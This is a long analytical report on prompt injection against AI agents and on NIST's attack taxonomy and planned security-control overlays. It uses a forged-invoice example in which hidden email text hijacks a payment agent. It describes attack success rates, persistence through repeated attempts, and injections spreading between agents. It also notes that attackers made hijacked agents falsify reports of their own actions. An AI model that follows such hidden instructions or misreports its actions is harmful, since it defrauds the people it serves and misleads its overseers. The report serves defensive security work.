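But when groups of AI agents in the same study worked together to develop new attacks and adapt them to each target, the strongest groups succeeded against even the most robust models. The same pattern appeared in January 2025, but human specialists had to find the new attacks then. Capable models can now do much of that work, which favours attackers.

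Results also vary widely by model. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs without added defences, across models ranging from the old Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that read technical documents and draft compliance paperwork from them. Hidden instructions worked 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and more than 83% of the time on each of three small open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never leaked data or dropped its original instructions, so most of its failures must have come from other types of attack, which a company testing only for leaks would have missed.

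### What can a certifier claim?

Suppose an auditor has to certify the invoice agent as secure. A red team sends it 300 forged invoices, and none of them changes a payment. If real attacks resemble the test attacks, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred will succeed. But an attacker has good reason to try something the red team didn't. The jump from 11% to 81% came from such a change, and more tests with the old attacks would not have predicted it.

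The choice of test attacks therefore matters more than their number. Attacks collected from weak models are a poor test of a strong one, so an auditor would want attacks that have worked on the most robust models, which are hard to get. Gray Swan published its test software but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. It gave the full set to CAISI and the UK institute, and it offers to run the full benchmark for others on request. An auditor who used the public set to test an agent built on Claude or GPT would be using attacks already known to fail.

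An attacker can also overcome a low success rate by making many attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, the lowest rate in the competition, an attacker who made 140 independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers know less than the participants did and would probably need more attempts, but sending 140 emails costs almost nothing and a false invoice could bring in $4,900. The participants also didn't seem to run out of ideas, since the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

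Better testing cannot close the gap completely, according to a mathematical argument by NIST's Apostol Vassilev. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent system with a finite set of axioms, if it can express arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as an axiom still leaves others unprovable. Vassilev argues that, similarly, some prompt can get past any finite set of guardrails, and that adding a guardrail against that prompt leaves other prompts that still work.

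The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026. It shows that such a prompt exists, but not how to find one or how long the search would take. A defence could therefore be imperfect in theory and still take too many resources to break. NIST concludes that organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly from attacks that succeed. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

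On this view, an auditor can truthfully certify only that a particular version of an agent withstood particular attacks on a particular date, not that the agent is secure against prompt injection in general. The certification needs an expiry date because it becomes less useful when the supplier changes the model or someone invents a new attack.

The auditor can be more certain about the damage a hijacked agent could do. Vassilev counts programs that restrict an agent's tools among the guardrails, but NIST traces the difficulty of building guardrails to human language, which offers endless ways to disguise an intention. A payment service that rejects every transfer above $5,000 only has to compare two numbers. If the agent's account cannot change that limit, the auditor can check that it holds whatever the model has read. A daily limit on total payments would be just as easy to check and would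 also stop the hundred false invoices for $4,900 each. Based on their data, Dziemian and colleagues similarly recommend system designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take.

### How NIST sorts attacks

A certificate listing the attacks an agent has withstood is useful only if its readers understand each attack's name the same way. NIST maintains a taxonomy for this purpose. The final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), published in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on the statistical, data-based workings of AI. Older taxonomies cover stolen passwords and other ordinary break-ins.

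The taxonomy first separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The table applies the generative AI categories to the false invoice with hidden text.

| Basis for sorting | Categories for generative AI | The false invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle stage | Training or deployment | Deployment, because the agent is already at work |
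| Goal | Disrupt the service (availability), make it act wrongly (integrity), extract information (privacy) or get around restrictions on its use (misuse) | Integrity, because the agent pays the wrong account |
| Capability | Control of training data, of the model or of resources the model reads; or the ability to send it queries | Control of a resource, namely the email |
| Knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (gray-box) or minimal (black-box) | Minimal, if the attacker knows only the email address |

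Knowing the attacker's capability is especially useful to a defender because it shows where to put the defence. An attacker who controlled part of the training data could pursue the same goal as the false invoice by teaching a model to favour a certain bank account. A filter on incoming email would not stop this, so the company would have to examine where its model came from.

The 2025 edition also introduced an index that gives attacks identifiers beginning with NISTAML. Two digits mark a broad class: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy, 04 for misuse and 05 for supply chain attacks. Three digits mark a specific attack. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and using an injection to extract private information from resources connected to the model, such as a mailbox, is NISTAML.039.

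An identifier doesn't always show the attacker's goal. The index lists NISTAML.015 under availability, integrity and privacy because one technique can serve all three. If the false invoice got the agent to write a competitor's price in a payment reference instead of changing the account number, the technique would still be NISTAML.015, but the goal would be privacy. A careful test report would give both the identifier and the goal. The index also omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, which the text uses for attacks on availability.

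In a slide presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev gave two reasons for the index. It lets people refer precisely to attacks and defences, and it helps companies build products that check compliance. NIST's overlay project uses the identifiers to select controls.

### Agents in the 2025 edition and the 2026 draft

The 2025 edition has only two paragraphs specifically on agent security. In them, Vassilev and colleagues warn that someone who hijacks an agent could use its tools to run code or steal data, and note that research on the subject was still at an early stage.

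The edition also describes injections that spread themselves, such as an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's address book. The defences it covers against indirect prompt injection include training models to trust some sources of instructions more than others, filtering out injections, and marking untrusted text. Vassilev and colleagues warn that none of these gives full protection. They suggest that designers may want to assume that injections will sometimes succeed and, for example, divide the work among several models with different permissions, as in the three-agent version of the invoice case.

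The index, however, has no separate class for agents. An assessor would have to file a chatbot's false summary and an agent's payment of a false invoice under the same number, NISTAML.015, although only the second loses money directly. The index also lacks entries for false notes in an agent's memory and forged messages between agents.

NIST released a draft of the next edition, renumbered SP 2400-102 E2026, on November 9, 2026. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and defences against them. The main addition is a separate index, the Agentic SI Attacks Taxonomy, alongside the general one. NIST intends both indexes to allow precise references. A red team could record which attacks on agents it had tried, and a buyer could ask a supplier about the same entries. This would make test reports easier to compare, but it wouldn't show how often an attack succeeds,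 and a supplier could mark every entry as tested after trying only old attacks.

The 2026 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* is an initial public draft, open for comment until December 18, 2026, and NIST may still change its entries. Until NIST finishes it, the 2025 edition remains the final version. Anyone who cites an identifier should state its edition.

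## How is an SP 800-53 overlay for AI built?

NIST is using these attack identifiers for its COSAiS overlays, none of which it has published yet. The most detailed text so far is an annotated outline for predictive AI, a discussion draft that NIST (2026) prepared for a workshop on January 14, 2026. The 12-page outline includes 11 sample entries that show how NIST intends to adapt a control to AI.

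### The method, step by step

Pillitteri and Vassilev presented the method in 2025, and NIST described the middle part of it more closely in the outline. Combined, the two versions have six steps:

1. NIST chooses a use case. The outline has two. In one, a model studies sensor data to predict when equipment will fail, and the system orders the maintenance. In the other, a model reads résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The organisation later updates both models with what actually happened, such as which candidates it hired.
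2. NIST assesses the risks that AI adds to the use case. It considers threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact, and looks for what is particular to that type of AI. Anyone can apply for a job, so outsiders can get data into the recruitment model much more easily than into the maintenance model, which reads the company's own sensors.
3. NIST maps attacks from its taxonomy to controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev's example is model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model itself, perhaps to plant a hidden backdoor. They matched it to 11 controls, including least privilege, malicious code protection and supply chain controls, and left the list open.
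4. NIST identifies the controls that it assumes an organisation already has.
5. NIST tailors the selected controls to the use case.
6. The organisation compares the result with its own controls and looks for gaps. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that organisations don't apply every control to every component. A company might encrypt its personnel database under SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest, but keep the recruitment model on an unencrypted drive.

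The overlay includes some controls that NIST assumes organisations already have. Five of the 11 sample entries are for controls in the moderate baseline, and NIST keeps them because an organisation may not know how to apply them to a model. The other six are outside that baseline, so most organisations that follow the overlay would have to add them. NIST also lists 48 further controls and enhancements as candidates, ranging from penetration testing to automatic voltage controls.

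According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, an overlay can tailor a baseline or be written without one. COSAiS combines the two approaches. NIST starts from attacks, so it can pick controls from anywhere in the catalogue, and it uses the baseline to decide what it can assume.

### The moderate-impact assumption

NIST assumes that the AI system is of moderate impact, that the organisation has implemented the whole moderate baseline, and that it has a working cybersecurity programme with a process for managing risk. *Managing Cybersecurity Risks in AI Use and Development* (2025), an article from the National Council on Teacher Retirement, quotes NIST's concept paper as saying that the overlays "will not be a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise". This keeps the overlays short, because NIST doesn't have to repeat its advice on passwords and backups in each one.

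Some systems will be high-impact. If a police force used the recruitment model to select undercover officers, a leak of the candidates' names could get people killed. The force would start from the high baseline, and the overlay's entries would still be useful. But NIST selected and worded these entries for serious rather than catastrophic harm, and the outline has no additional instructions for high-impact systems. The force would have to decide for itself, for example, how much more often to test the model for leaks and how to apply the controls found only in the high baseline to a model.

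An organisation without the moderate baseline has a bigger problem, because NIST may include a control enhancement in an overlay without its base control, assuming that the organisation has already implemented the base control in the underlying IT. For example, the samples include SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, but not SC-7, the base control on traffic at a system's boundary. A small company that treated the overlay as a complete checklist might test whether its model reveals training data in its answers, but leave its network so open that an intruder could copy the entire model.

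NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) acknowledges that municipalities, first responders and small businesses may lack the resources that the baselines assume. Such organisations can partly make up for this by inheriting common controls, which another organisation runs on their behalf. A small business that rents its recruitment model from a cloud provider could rely on the provider's locked server rooms and network monitoring. It would still have to check that this protection is sufficient for its own risks, and decide for itself which employees may see the applicants' files.

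A federal office with a low-impact system has a milder version of the problem. The low baseline doesn't include AC-6, Least Privilege, but NIST's entry for AC-6 is written for organisations that have already adopted it. The office could easily read the new AI advice and miss that it first has to adopt the control.

An organisation that fully complies with the moderate baseline may be less protected than it seems. In SP 800-53B, NIST lists threats that the baselines don't address, including insiders and advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time), and advises organisations that face them to add controls. Both of these threats matter for AI because an employee with access to the training data, or an intruder who has taken over that employee's account, is well placed to poison a model.

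NIST seems unsure of this assumption. It says in a footnote that it intends to revisit the assumption, and it asked reviewers for other ways to identify the controls an organisation should already have. The concept paper took a simpler approach. According to NCTR, it gave examples of what NIST would assume, such as account management, configuration management and incident response. A small company could check a short list like that in a few days, while a whole baseline might take months.

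### What one entry contains

Each entry in the outline follows a template. It starts with the control's number and name and whether the control is in the moderate baseline. It then lists the phases of the AI life cycle in which the control applies (model training, deployment, maintenance or all of them continuously) and any assumptions behind the entry. The main part is the tailoring, in which NIST can recommend a value for a parameter, change the control's wording, add to its discussion, suggest related controls or give further references. The entry ends with the identifiers of the attacks the control is meant to counter.

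The table shows how NIST filled in the template for three controls. The attack names come from the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

| | AC-6, Least Privilege | RA-5, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Life-cycle phase | Continuous | Continuous | Deployment and maintenance |
| What NIST tailored | Discussion | Discussion and one parameter | Discussion |
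| Attacks | Model poisoning (NISTAML.011), data poisoning (.013) | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) | Privacy compromises in general (.03), model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) |

Model poisoning has more than one identifier because the taxonomy sorts it by the attacker's goal. NISTAML.011 covers attacks that make a model useless, and NISTAML.026 covers attacks that make it give wrong results.

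In the discussion it adds to **AC-6**, NIST applies least privilege to the services, models and data pipelines of a predictive system, and names AI agents among the non-human identities that need limits. It suggests separate accounts for the pipeline that trains the model, the service that runs it and the software that monitors it. In the recruitment case, the account that runs the model could read new résumés but not change the training data, so an intruder who took over that account couldn't use it to poison the next version of the model.

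This works only against attackers who need an account. Suppose several strong applicants agree to put the same odd phrase in their résumés, and the company hires most of them. When the company updates the model with these results, the model may learn to favour the phrase. A weak applicant can then use it to get an interview, without anyone having exceeded their privileges. SI-10, Information Input Validation, comes closer to addressing this problem, but NIST has only listed it as a candidate control and has not worked out an entry for it.

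**RA-5** is the only sample in which NIST fills in a parameter. The catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST recommends scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". An assessor can easily check the first scan. The second depends on what the organisation regards as significant, and a company that updates its recruitment model after every round of hiring could reasonably count those updates as significant or not. The third still leaves the organisation to choose the interval.

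The connection to poisoning is also indirect. Vulnerability scanners mostly compare software with lists of known flaws. They can find an outdated machine learning library that would let an attacker reach the model, and under the added discussion, organisations should include such libraries in their scans. But a poisoned model is a normal file with different numbers in it, so an ordinary scan would not detect the poisoning. A company that relied on RA-5 against NISTAML.026 would close one route to the model but could not tell whether an attacker had already used it.

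**SC-7(10)** covers data exfiltration. Traditional defences detect data leaving the network, such as a large overnight upload, but the attacks NIST lists here can work through the model's ordinary answers. In model extraction, the attacker asks enough questions to build a copy of the model. Reconstruction recovers individual training records, membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and property inference reveals facts about the data as a whole. For example, a rejected applicant could use membership inference to try to find out whether the company had trained its model on her old application, and her queries would look like normal use to a firewall.

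NIST therefore stretches the control considerably, from files that cross a boundary to information revealed in a model's answers. It suggests testing whether an attacker could put data into the model that helps extract more from it, and says that the frequency of tests may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. It doesn't suggest limiting the number of queries or the detail of the answers, although either would make extraction harder. In the discussion, NIST also quotes a sentence from the taxonomy's chapter on generative AI about attackers who extract more when they already know more. That may hold for predictive models too, but NIST doesn't explain how it would apply to a model that returns only a score.

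The mapping is rough elsewhere too. NIST links SC-5(3), an enhancement for detecting denial-of-service attacks, only to model extraction, which is an attack on privacy. This may be because both attacks can involve an unusual number of queries, but NIST doesn't say so. Five of the attacks on predictive AI in the taxonomy's index, including backdoor poisoning, appear in none of the 11 entries. NIST describes the entries as illustrative and the list of controls as incomplete, so it can still correct these faults in a public draft.

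### Does an explanation count as a safeguard?

NIST adds to the discussion text in all 11 entries, but it sets a new parameter value only in RA-5 and doesn't change the wording of any control. A sceptic could conclude that the overlay consists of existing controls with comments.

But comments are a legitimate form of tailoring under SP 800-53B, and they can change what an organisation does. CM-2, Baseline Configuration, requires a record of how a system is set up. A company could satisfy it by listing its servers and software versions. NIST's added discussion extends that record to model architectures, data pipelines and machine learning libraries. If the recruitment model started rejecting everyone over 50, the company could use the record to find out what had changed.

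The weakness is that only the control statement sets a requirement, and the discussion just helps organisations apply it. Much of NIST's added text is also weakly worded. Under AC-6, organisations "consider" assigning separate accounts, so a company that considered it and decided against it has done what NIST asked. NIST is firmer under SA-15(1), Quality Metrics, where it doesn't expect organisations to deploy models that fail their own quality metrics. That is close to a rule, but an assessor who works from the control statement may never enforce it. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect assessors to be able to reuse SP 800-53A, NIST's existing guide to assessing controls. If the wording of a control stays the same, the assessor's questions probably will too.

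For an organisation that has only the moderate baseline, SC-7(10) is a new safeguard even though its wording is years old, because the organisation would not otherwise have adopted it. The same is true of the other five entries from outside the baseline, which include threat modelling by developers and the detection of unauthorised commands. For these six entries, the selection matters more than the comments. AC-6, CM-2 and the other controls from the baseline add no firm duty apart from the scans under RA-5, but they make it harder for a company to argue that least privilege is irrelevant to its training pipeline.

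This falls short of what Pillitteri and Vassilev wanted from the project, which was guidance that people can assess consistently. Two assessors could read the same comment and disagree about whether a company with one shared account for training and monitoring has met AC-6. NIST's template allows changes to control wording as well as to the discussion, so NIST could address this by moving its firmest sentences into the control wording. It has also invited reviewers to propose controls that are missing from SP 800-53, which suggests that it hasn't ruled out a bigger change.

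### The planned series and its delays

NIST plans to publish the overlays as Interagency Reports (IRs), a series it uses for technical work. The table lists the volumes in their planned order of release, with dates from the January 2026 outline.

| Volume | Subject | Planned public draft |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology | By the end of June 2026 |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | By the end of June 2026 |
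| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | During 2026 and 2027 |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers | During 2026 and 2027 |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, single and multiple | During 2026 and 2027 |

NIST intends to finish all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources". It will then release the overlays as data files, which organisations could load into the software they use to track controls. An organisation that uses several types of AI can combine the volumes. NIST stresses in its FAQ that nobody is required to use any of them.

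The dates in the table come from NIST's second schedule. When NIST (2025) released the concept paper on August 14, 2025, it aimed to publish a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2025. Instead, it released the outline in January 2026. NIST took comments on the outline until February 13 and promised drafts of the first two volumes by the end of the third fiscal quarter, in June.

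NIST had not released a public draft by December 2, 2026, which made the first two volumes five months late by the second timetable and about a year late by the first. The newest text on its project page was still the January outline, and the only later news there was the name change in October. NIST has not explained the delay on the page.

The delay matters most for the agent volume because it comes last. NIST could write it before the others are finished, but IR 8605 is supposed to set out the method for the whole series. NIST also plans to revise earlier volumes as it learns from later ones. With no draft of the method at the end of 2026, finishing five volumes in 2027 looks optimistic.

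NIST could benefit from waiting to build the agent overlay until it completes the 2026 edition of its attack taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues. It designed the mapping around the 2025 edition. With the new edition, it could build the overlay from the new index of attacks on agents instead of adapting identifiers meant for chatbots, but it would also have to check whether the identifiers in the predictive entries still match.

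## What would the single-agent and multi-agent overlays have to cover?

COSAiS has separate use cases for single-agent and multi-agent systems, but NIST plans to cover both in one volume, IR 8605D, which it plans to release last. On December 2, 2026, NIST's project page still listed both among its "proposed use cases" and offered no outline or draft for either. The best guide to the volume is therefore the August 2025 concept paper, which gives an audience, a purpose and example deployments for each use case.

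### The two use cases

The single-agent overlay is for organisations that use an agent to automate business tasks with limited human supervision. The concept paper gives two examples, which Abaya describes in an article for the IT company Pellera Technologies. The first is an enterprise copilot that can access a user's emails, files and calendar, as well as company systems such as customer records. It can also take actions such as creating a calendar entry or filing an IT request. The second is a coding assistant that can read and edit the company's source code, submit changes, write and run tests, browse internal and public web pages, and help deploy new versions.

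The two agents need different protection. A hijacked copilot can expose almost everything one employee knows, but its mistakes mostly affect that employee and the people they work with. A coding assistant may never see a private email, but a flaw it adds to the code can reach every customer. It also reads public web pages, where anyone can leave instructions for it.

The multi-agent overlay is for organisations that coordinate several agents in a complex workflow. In its example, expense reimbursement, agents extract data from receipts, check each claim against company policy and send approved claims for payment. This is close to the three-agent version of the invoice case but easier to defend, because expense claims come from employees, whom the company knows and can discipline, while anyone can email an invoice. In September 2025, Digital Health Insights described multi-agent systems as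 still early in adoption, which may explain why the concept paper has only one example. *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (Collins, 2025) reported that NIST asked readers whether its examples matched real use and which cases were missing.

The purpose statements on NIST's use-case page are definitions. The one for multi-agent systems repeats most of the single-agent text and adds that the agents coordinate their actions. All five use cases have the same security goal: to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That goal suits a copilot that might leak files better than it suits the invoice agent, because a false payment reveals no secret, deletes no record and leaves the system running. A false payment is a failure of integrity only if integrity covers correct actions as well as accurate data. NIST's attack taxonomy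 already uses the word in that wider sense, and the agent overlay would have to do the same.

### Access and privilege (AC-3 and AC-6)

NIST has published no control entries for agents, so this application of eight existing controls to the invoice agent is an illustration and not NIST's text.

AC-3, Access Enforcement, requires a system to enforce the access rights that the organisation has approved. AC-6, Least Privilege, limits which rights the organisation should approve. The company would let the agent read the mailbox, search the order database and make payments of up to $5,000. The mail server, the database and the payment service would block any other action by the agent. Those systems need to enforce the limits because an attacker's hidden text may override a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions.

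Both controls are hard to apply to an agent because the right to use a tool does not make every use of it appropriate. A conventional payroll program may be able to pay anyone, but its programmers have fixed whom it pays and when. An agent decides this anew for every email, so its access rights are the only firm limit on what it does. The company would therefore have to allow a payment only if a purchase order exists, the amount matches it and the money goes to the bank account already on file. AC-3(13), an enhancement on attribute-based access control, allows such rules. They would stop the false invoice for $4,900 if it named a new account.

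Such rules work because paying invoices is a narrow job. Nobody could write them for an enterprise copilot, because its job is whatever its user asks for next, and the access "necessary" for that is close to everything the user can reach. AC-6(8) would at least limit the copilot to the user's own access. FedRAMP's *Access Control* describes this enhancement as preventing specified software from running with more privilege than the user who runs it. FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, applies it to all software except what an organisation explicitly documents.

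The cap is high for a copilot, since many employees can delete every file in a shared folder. It is hard to apply to the invoice agent, because an incoming email starts the agent and the nearest thing to a user is the sender, who should have no access to the payment service. The company would have to name the employee or department on whose authority the agent acts. NIST has taken up the question of whose authority an agent acts on in its separate work on agent identity.

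The timing of access is another difficulty. In its outline for predictive AI, NIST expects the access needs of people and non-human identities to change over a model's life. The invoice agent's needs change within minutes, because it needs the mailbox at the start of a task and the payment tool only at the end. An overlay could recommend granting access to the payment tool for one matched invoice and revoking it afterwards, so that an agent hijacked while reading email would have no access to the tool.

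### Records and proof (AU-2 and AU-10)

Under AU-2 (Event Logging), an organisation chooses which types of events its system logs, explains why these are enough for a later investigation and reviews the choice from time to time. The company would log every payment, login and refused request.

That might be enough for ordinary software, because an investigator who knows which payment went out can read the program's code to find out why. An agent's code doesn't contain the reason, which depends on the text the model was reading and how the model responded to it that time. Running the same email through the model again may produce a different result. The company would have to keep the full text of the email, including any invisible parts, together with the model version, the agent's instructions and every tool call. This log would be large, and it would need its own protection because it would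 be full of prices and bank details.

The mail server and the payment service should log the agent's actions, and the agent's account should not have permission to change the log. The log should not rely on the agent's own report of its actions, because an attacker can falsify that report, as participants in the Gray Swan competition did.

AU-10, Non-repudiation, is stricter. According to STIG Viewer, it requires "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed a specified action. The control's discussion, reproduced by the security company Tenable, gives approving a procurement request as one example, which is close to what the invoice agent does. The company could give the agent a cryptographic key and have it sign each payment order. NIST would have to add AU-10, which is only in the high baseline, because COSAiS assumes the moderate baseline,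 where the other seven controls already are.

After a hijacking, a signature would confirm that the agent sent the payment, which nobody doubts, but it would not settle whether the company authorised it. The bank and the company could both accept the signature and still disagree about who bears the loss. Larger payments, which a clerk approves, raise a similar problem. If the clerk relied on a summary that a hijacked agent wrote, a record of the approval is little evidence of what the clerk believed they were approving. An overlay could reduce this problem by recommending that the clerk's screen show the original invoice and that the company record what was on the screen.

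### Inputs and boundaries (SI-10 and SC-7)

SI-10, Information Input Validation, requires an organisation to check that specified inputs are valid, for example in their length, characters or range of values. This works well for parts of an invoice, such as checking that the amount is a number and that the order number exists.

The rest of the email has no valid form to check against, since honest suppliers also sometimes write "We have changed banks". In the predictive outline's entry for SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests examining inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". A filter can recognise SQL commands because SQL, a database language, has a fixed grammar, but an attacker who writes in English can rephrase a request until the filter misses it.

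SI-10 still helps if the company checks what the model is about to do instead of what it reads. A payment order is an input to the payment service, which can validate it by comparing the amount and account with stored records. The control needs no change because it lets the organisation decide which inputs to check.

SI-10(5) goes further by restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The company could accept invoices only through a web form with fixed fields, which would remove most places to hide text but also much of the reason for having an agent. Accepting emails only from known suppliers would be easier for both the company and its suppliers. An attacker would then have to break into a supplier's mailbox, but invoice fraudsters already do this.

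SC-7, Boundary Protection, is easier to apply to agents. It requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at the system's outer edge and at key points inside it. The company can let the invoice agent connect to the mail server, the database, the payment service and the model provider, and block every other address. If an attacker then tells the agent to download a malicious program, as CAISI's staff did in their tests, the connection fails.

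But the permitted connections still let false invoices in and let data out in payment references. The boundary is even weaker for a coding assistant that browses the web, because any page may contain instructions and any page request can carry data out in the URL. Blocking the web would make the assistant much less useful. A more practical rule would stop the agent from contacting outside addresses for the rest of a task once it has opened a confidential file. SC-7 allows such a rule, but the usual tools for implementing it filter traffic by destination and don't track what the agent has done during the task.

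### Changes and suppliers (CM-3 and SA-9)

CM-3, Configuration Change Control, requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change need approval, review each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, and keep records. For the invoice agent, this would cover a new model version, an extra tool or a higher payment limit. It should also cover changes to the agent's instructions, because one added sentence can significantly alter the agent's behaviour. NIST warns in its predictive outline that even minor configuration changes could have the same effect on a model.

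CM-3 relies on somebody proposing a change before it happens. An agent with a memory changes its own future behaviour without proposing anything, for example by saving a false note about a supplier's bank account. The company could treat every note as a configuration change, but then a clerk would have to approve hundreds of trivial ones. If it treated them all as ordinary data, nobody would review the false account number. An overlay could set the approval rule by what a note affects. The agent could freely note that a supplier sends its invoices as PDFs, but a note that affects where money goes would need approval.

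The problem is more serious for coding assistants because they may be able to edit the files that define them, including their instructions and permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) proposes treating these definitions as part of the software supply chain. It adapts the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, to an agent's configuration. A reviewer could then see which instructions and tools each version of the agent had.

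SA-9, External System Services, requires an organisation to make outside providers meet its security requirements, to define who oversees them, and to keep monitoring whether they comply. The company with the invoice agent would have to do this for the model provider, the maker of the mailbox connector and the bank.

A model provider can meet every such requirement, including encrypting the data and vetting its staff, and still make the agent less safe by releasing a new model version that is easier to hijack. The company using the agent would want notice of each new version and time to repeat its injection tests before switching, but a small customer can rarely negotiate either. An overlay could help by giving many customers the same clause to ask for.

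SA-9 also assumes that a person chose the provider. Many agents connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, and an agent with enough freedom could start using a tool that nobody at the company has heard of. AC-20, on external systems, similarly relies on trust relationships with the organisations that run those systems. The simplest remedy is a list of approved tools that the agent cannot extend.

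### The three-agent version

The same controls apply when one agent reads the invoices, another matches them to orders and a third pays them. This is also an illustration, since NIST has written no multi-agent entries.

Trust between the agents is the most obvious new problem. The paying agent receives a message that an invoice matches its order, and has to decide whether to rely on it. Under SC-7, the company could treat each link between agents as an internal boundary and block messages from anywhere else. Under AU-10, each agent could sign its messages. Neither step ensures that a message is true. If a hijacked reading agent passes on a false account number and the matching agent repeats it, the false number reaches the paying agent in a properly signed message from the agent it expects.

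SI-10 is more useful here than in the single-agent case, because the company designs the messages between its own agents. It could limit them to an order number, a supplier number and an amount, with no field for a bank account. The paying agent would look up the account in the supplier register, so the false number could not reach it. A company that divides the work like this may be safer than one with a single agent. Most of this benefit disappears if the agents write to each other in ordinary English, since an injection can then travel from one to the next. NIST's expense example might need some free text, because a claim for an expensive dinner usually comes with an explanation.

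Permissions can also pass along the chain unintentionally. The reading agent isn't authorized to make payments, but it can cause one by sending the paying agent the right message. AC-3 doesn't prevent this, because the paying agent acts within its own rights. An assessor who checked the agents one by one would find that each complied with AC-6, even if a stranger could trigger a payment by email. The overlay should therefore have assessors examine the whole chain and determine what an attacker who controlled only the reading agent could do.

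*SentinelAgent* (2026), a proposal for federal multi-agent systems, addresses this by narrowing the scope of each delegation and revoking permissions along the whole chain. It also applies AC-5, Separation of Duties, by requiring at least two agents for high-risk operations. The rule works in accounting because two people rarely make the same mistake or both want to steal. Two agents are less independent, because the same email may fool both, even if they run on different models. A clerk or a simple program that compares account numbers would be a more independent check than a second agent.

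Errors are harder to notice than attacks as they spread between agents. Suppose the reading agent misreads $480 as $4,800. The matching agent should flag the mismatch with the $480 order, but a language model may instead attribute the difference to something like a delivery charge and approve the invoice. The paying agent then receives a confirmed match, so the error looks more credible at each step. A fixed rule that rejects any difference above, say, 2% would stop this error.

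To investigate such a case under AU-2, the company would need the same transaction number in all three agents' logs, since each log may look correct by itself. CM-3 also needs a wider review, because a new model in the reading agent changes what the other two receive even though nobody has changed their configuration. If the three agents come from different suppliers, the company might have a sound SA-9 arrangement with each supplier, yet no supplier may be responsible for how the agents work together.

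### Can tailoring do the job, or does NIST need new controls?

NIST has not settled how different agents are from other software. The concept paper, as quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, calls modern AI systems "predominantly software" but says they bring different security challenges. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks the public how AI agents differ from other software agents and how identity standards might need to change for them.

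In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 comments that NIST received on agent security in March 2026. The most common position, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was that NIST should add overlays and profiles for agents to its current frameworks rather than create a parallel one. Practitioners also seem to want control-level guidance. Katerina Megas of NIST told MeriTalk that participants in workshops on the Cyber AI Profile had asked for it.

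*SentinelAgent* is the most detailed attempt to show that the existing catalogue is enough. It maps 20 controls from nine families to the steps by which one agent delegates work to another, such as issuing a credential, calling a tool or checking an output. It includes every control whose scope overlaps with at least one of those steps, and it calls the result immediately actionable.

The mapping shows that existing controls are relevant to agents, but it is harder to show that they are sufficient. AC-5 applies to a pair of agents, but that doesn't make the pair a good safeguard. Much of the protection would also come from the enforcement system that *SentinelAgent* proposes rather than from the wording of the controls.

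Its selection is also questionable in places. Its audit controls don't include AU-10, although proof of who sent a message helps to reconstruct a chain of delegation. It leaves out SC-5, Denial-of-Service Protection, as a matter of network infrastructure that doesn't involve agents. But two agents that keep returning the same invoice to each other could use up the company's model budget or block the queue. NIST warns of a "self-inflicted" denial of service from uncontrolled iterations in its predictive outline, under an enhancement of SC-5.

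*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* argues that the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile and newer extensions for agents don't prescribe supply-chain controls for agent definitions. That is a fair criticism of those documents, but SP 800-53 already has controls on provenance and signed components. An overlay could apply them to an agent's instructions without adding new controls.

Several commenters in Wallsten and Oh Lam's review, including Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, want at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning ordinary software that applies fixed rules to whatever the model proposes. AC-25, Reference Monitor, is a close match in the catalogue. It describes a mechanism that the system must always use, that nobody can tamper with and that is small enough to test thoroughly.

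The table lists safeguards that the invoice cases call for, with the closest entry in SP 800-53.

| Safeguard | Closest control or enhancement | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on each payment | AC-3(13), Attribute-based Access Control | No |
| Two people approve a risky action | AC-3(2), Dual Authorization | No |
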